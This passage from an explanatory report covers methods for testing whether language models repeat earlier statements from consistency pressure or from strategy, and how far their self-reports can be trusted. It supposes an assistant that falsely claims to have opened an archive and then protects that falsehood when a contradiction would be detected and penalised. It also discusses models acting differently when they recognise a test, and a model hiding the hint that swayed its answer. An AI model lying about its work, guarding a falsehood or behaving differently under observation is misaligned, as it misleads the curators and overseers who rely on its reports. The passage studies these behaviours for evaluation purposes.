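A researcher can test for strategic consistency by separately varying whether the questioner could notice a contradiction and whether a contradiction would have bad consequences for the AI system. In the example of the assistant that falsely claimed to have opened the archive, the curator either has a transcript of the claim or has no record of it, and a contradiction either ends the assistant's assignment or has no consequence. The assistant's own context contains the claim in all four versions. The rates below, again invented, show how often it repeats the claim.

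| | Curator has a transcript | Curator has no record |
|---|---|---|
| A contradiction ends the assignment | 92% | 70% |
| A contradiction has no consequence | 78% | 71% |

The transcript raises agreement by 22 points when a contradiction is costly and by 7 points when it isn't. The difference between these effects is

$$(0.92-0.70)-(0.78-0.71)=0.15$$

Strategy predicts a positive difference, because an agent that wants to avoid a penalty should care about detection only when there is one. Continuation predicts a difference near zero. The second row also controls for the possibility that a model reads the mention of a transcript as a request for matching answers. That request would be present in both rows, so its effect should mostly cancel out, unless the rates are close to 100% and have little room to rise.

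Running the same four versions with a true statement would help interpret the result. If the assistant responds to detection and consequences the same way when it really did open the archive, it may just be more careful to match its record when the stakes are high. A larger effect for the false statement would suggest that it is protecting the falsehood.

The false statement has to be in the text. In Shkolnikov's game with the secret number, there was no chosen number to contradict until one appeared in the text. The researcher should also ask the model what the curator knows and what consequences a contradiction would have, and report results separately for runs in which it answers correctly. Because the lost assignment exists only in the prompt, even a clear positive result would show only that the model's answers respond to incentives in the scenario, not that the model has a lasting aim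 of its own.

### Questions without an answer key

All these tests are harder when nobody can say which answer is right. On a moral question, a researcher can still compare the answers a system gives fresh with those it gives after an earlier answer, as Huang and Zhang did, but this comparison doesn't show which view is better.

A researcher can test for consistency pressure by recording two new forecasts of the same event, one with the model's earlier forecast visible and one with it hidden, and scoring both when the outcome is known. A common measure is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a model first gave a bill an 80% chance of passing. After bad news about the vote, it gives 65% with the earlier forecast visible and 40% with it hidden. If the bill fails, the scores are 0.42 and 0.16, and lower is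 better. One bill is weak evidence, but average scores over several hundred events would show whether seeing earlier forecasts makes new ones less accurate. The events must take place after the model's training data ends, because otherwise the data may include the outcomes.

When a model plays a fictional role, researchers can define in advance which statements about the character are true. *PsyInterviewee* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gave simulated mental health patients fixed profiles and scored fidelity to the profile separately from consistency within the interview. On a scale from 1 to 5, one of the two automated judges gave PSYCHE, an existing simulator, 5.0 for consistency over time and 1.0 for keeping to its profile. PSYCHE's simulated patients had invented clinical details and then remained consistent with them.

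Reports about a model's own states are the hardest case. In *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports* (2023), Ethan Perez and Robert Long argued that such reports were unreliable in the models of the time, partly because models learn to repeat what people say about themselves. They proposed training models on questions about themselves that have known answers, hoping that the ability to answer these would carry over to questions without known answers. Their proposed checks included consistency across contexts and evidence from inside the model. Given the results on self-consistent errors, the consistency check is weak on its own, because a model that had learned a standard human answer would also pass it.

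Some recent tests compare self-reports with behavior. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) had models describe their own traits and had people rate how the models behaved. The human raters agreed moderately well with an automated judge, with an average correlation of 0.51, but the models' self-reports barely matched the human ratings. For guardedness, the trait that people rated most reliably, the correlation between self-reports and human ratings was −0.14, although the ratings were reliable enough to allow a correlation of about 0.78. The models' self-reported talkativeness did not predict how many words they wrote.

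A self-description can also be accurate without showing self-knowledge. If most assistants are polite, a model that describes itself as polite will usually be right. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) controls for this by testing whether a model's self-description predicts its behavior in other contexts better than other models' behavior does. It concludes that these descriptions are largely generic and finds no improvement in more capable models.

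Researchers can check narrower claims more directly, such as a model's statement about which information it relied on. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) tests these statements by removing the information and asking the same question again. One question was which twentieth-century leader Ramón Mercader assassinated, and the attached data wrongly named Fidel Castro. Without this hint, the model answered "Leon Trotsky" four times out of four. With it, the model concluded its reasoning in favor of Castro and did not acknowledge the source. The method requires judging whether two answers are the same. In one case, the automated judge treated "rain" and "raindrops" as different answers and wrongly concluded that a suggestion had influenced the model.

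In other experiments, researchers create an internal state themselves, so they know what a correct report would be. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) altered a model's activations at a chosen position and asked the model whether and where this had happened. It also included trials without any alteration. The model couldn't have worked out the position from an earlier answer in the context, so consistency with a past statement can't explain a correct report.

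*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) tests whether a report and the behavior it describes have a common cause inside the model, without judging what the report claims. In models whose self-reports were faithful, preferences were represented in the same place as the apparent mechanism of self-report. The method could eventually help with claims that nobody can check, since a shared cause would distinguish a real report from a repeated phrase. So far, it has worked only with simple preferences in one model family, and it can tell groups of models apart but not individual models.

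### What can distort the results

A model may recognize that it is being tested, since few users replace an assistant's answer with "xx," and a strategic model would then have a reason to behave differently. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* partly checks for this by running each experiment with and without naming it, and with either the textbook material or invented material of the same structure. A researcher could similarly present the hidden-answer test as routine catalogue work on invented objects. The study also counts refusals separately, so that they aren't mistaken for kept answers. However, no one can be certain that a task is absent from a model's training data.

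The answer format can itself cause a model to change its answers. In *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026), closed models changed their answers about as often when researchers repeated a multiple-choice question unchanged as when they reordered the options. Without the unchanged repeats, the researchers could have wrongly attributed the changes to the new order. Flip rates also fell as accuracy rose, with a rank correlation of −0.88 for moderately accurate models on four-option questions. A low flip rate may therefore just mean that a model knows the answers.

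On yes/no questions, a user's disagreement can also make a model say "no" more often, whichever way the question is phrased. Huang and Zhang asked each question in two opposite phrasings, so that a model with a settled view would say "yes" to exactly one of them. On the arithmetic task, a user's fairly confident opposing opinion reduced the excess of "yes" answers by 13.5 percentage points. A test with only one phrasing would count part of this shift toward "no" as a change of mind. Using both phrasings removes most of the distortion, unless the model already gives the same answer to one of them every time.

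An earlier answer can also contain information the model is right to use, especially if it includes a calculation or a quotation. Comparing the model's responses with and without the earlier answer visible then measures the combined effect of that information and consistency pressure. Researchers can partly separate the two by showing, in separate trials, the answer alone, the answer with its work, and the same work credited to another source. Stating in the prompt how reliable the earlier answer was makes the ideal response easier to calculate, but it also makes the test less like ordinary use.

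Finally, results often don't transfer to other models, tasks or wordings of the same challenge. Huang and Zhang ranked ten models by how far a user's opposing opinion moved them, and again by how far a challenge without an opinion did. The two rankings were almost unrelated (an average correlation of −0.01). On the moral stories, GPT-5 mini changed its answers 38 percentage points more often after an opposing opinion than after no challenge, but only 5 points more often after a mild dispute. In Hussain and Nielbo's tests, Yi-1.5-34B-Chat was the steadiest model on two multiple-choice exams, but when it had to answer in its own words, it abandoned 63% of its right answers after peers gave wrong ones. The most useful test for the curator's assistant would therefore use questions from her own archive, along with notes in the format the assistant saves, and the museum would need to repeat it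 whenever the underlying model changes.
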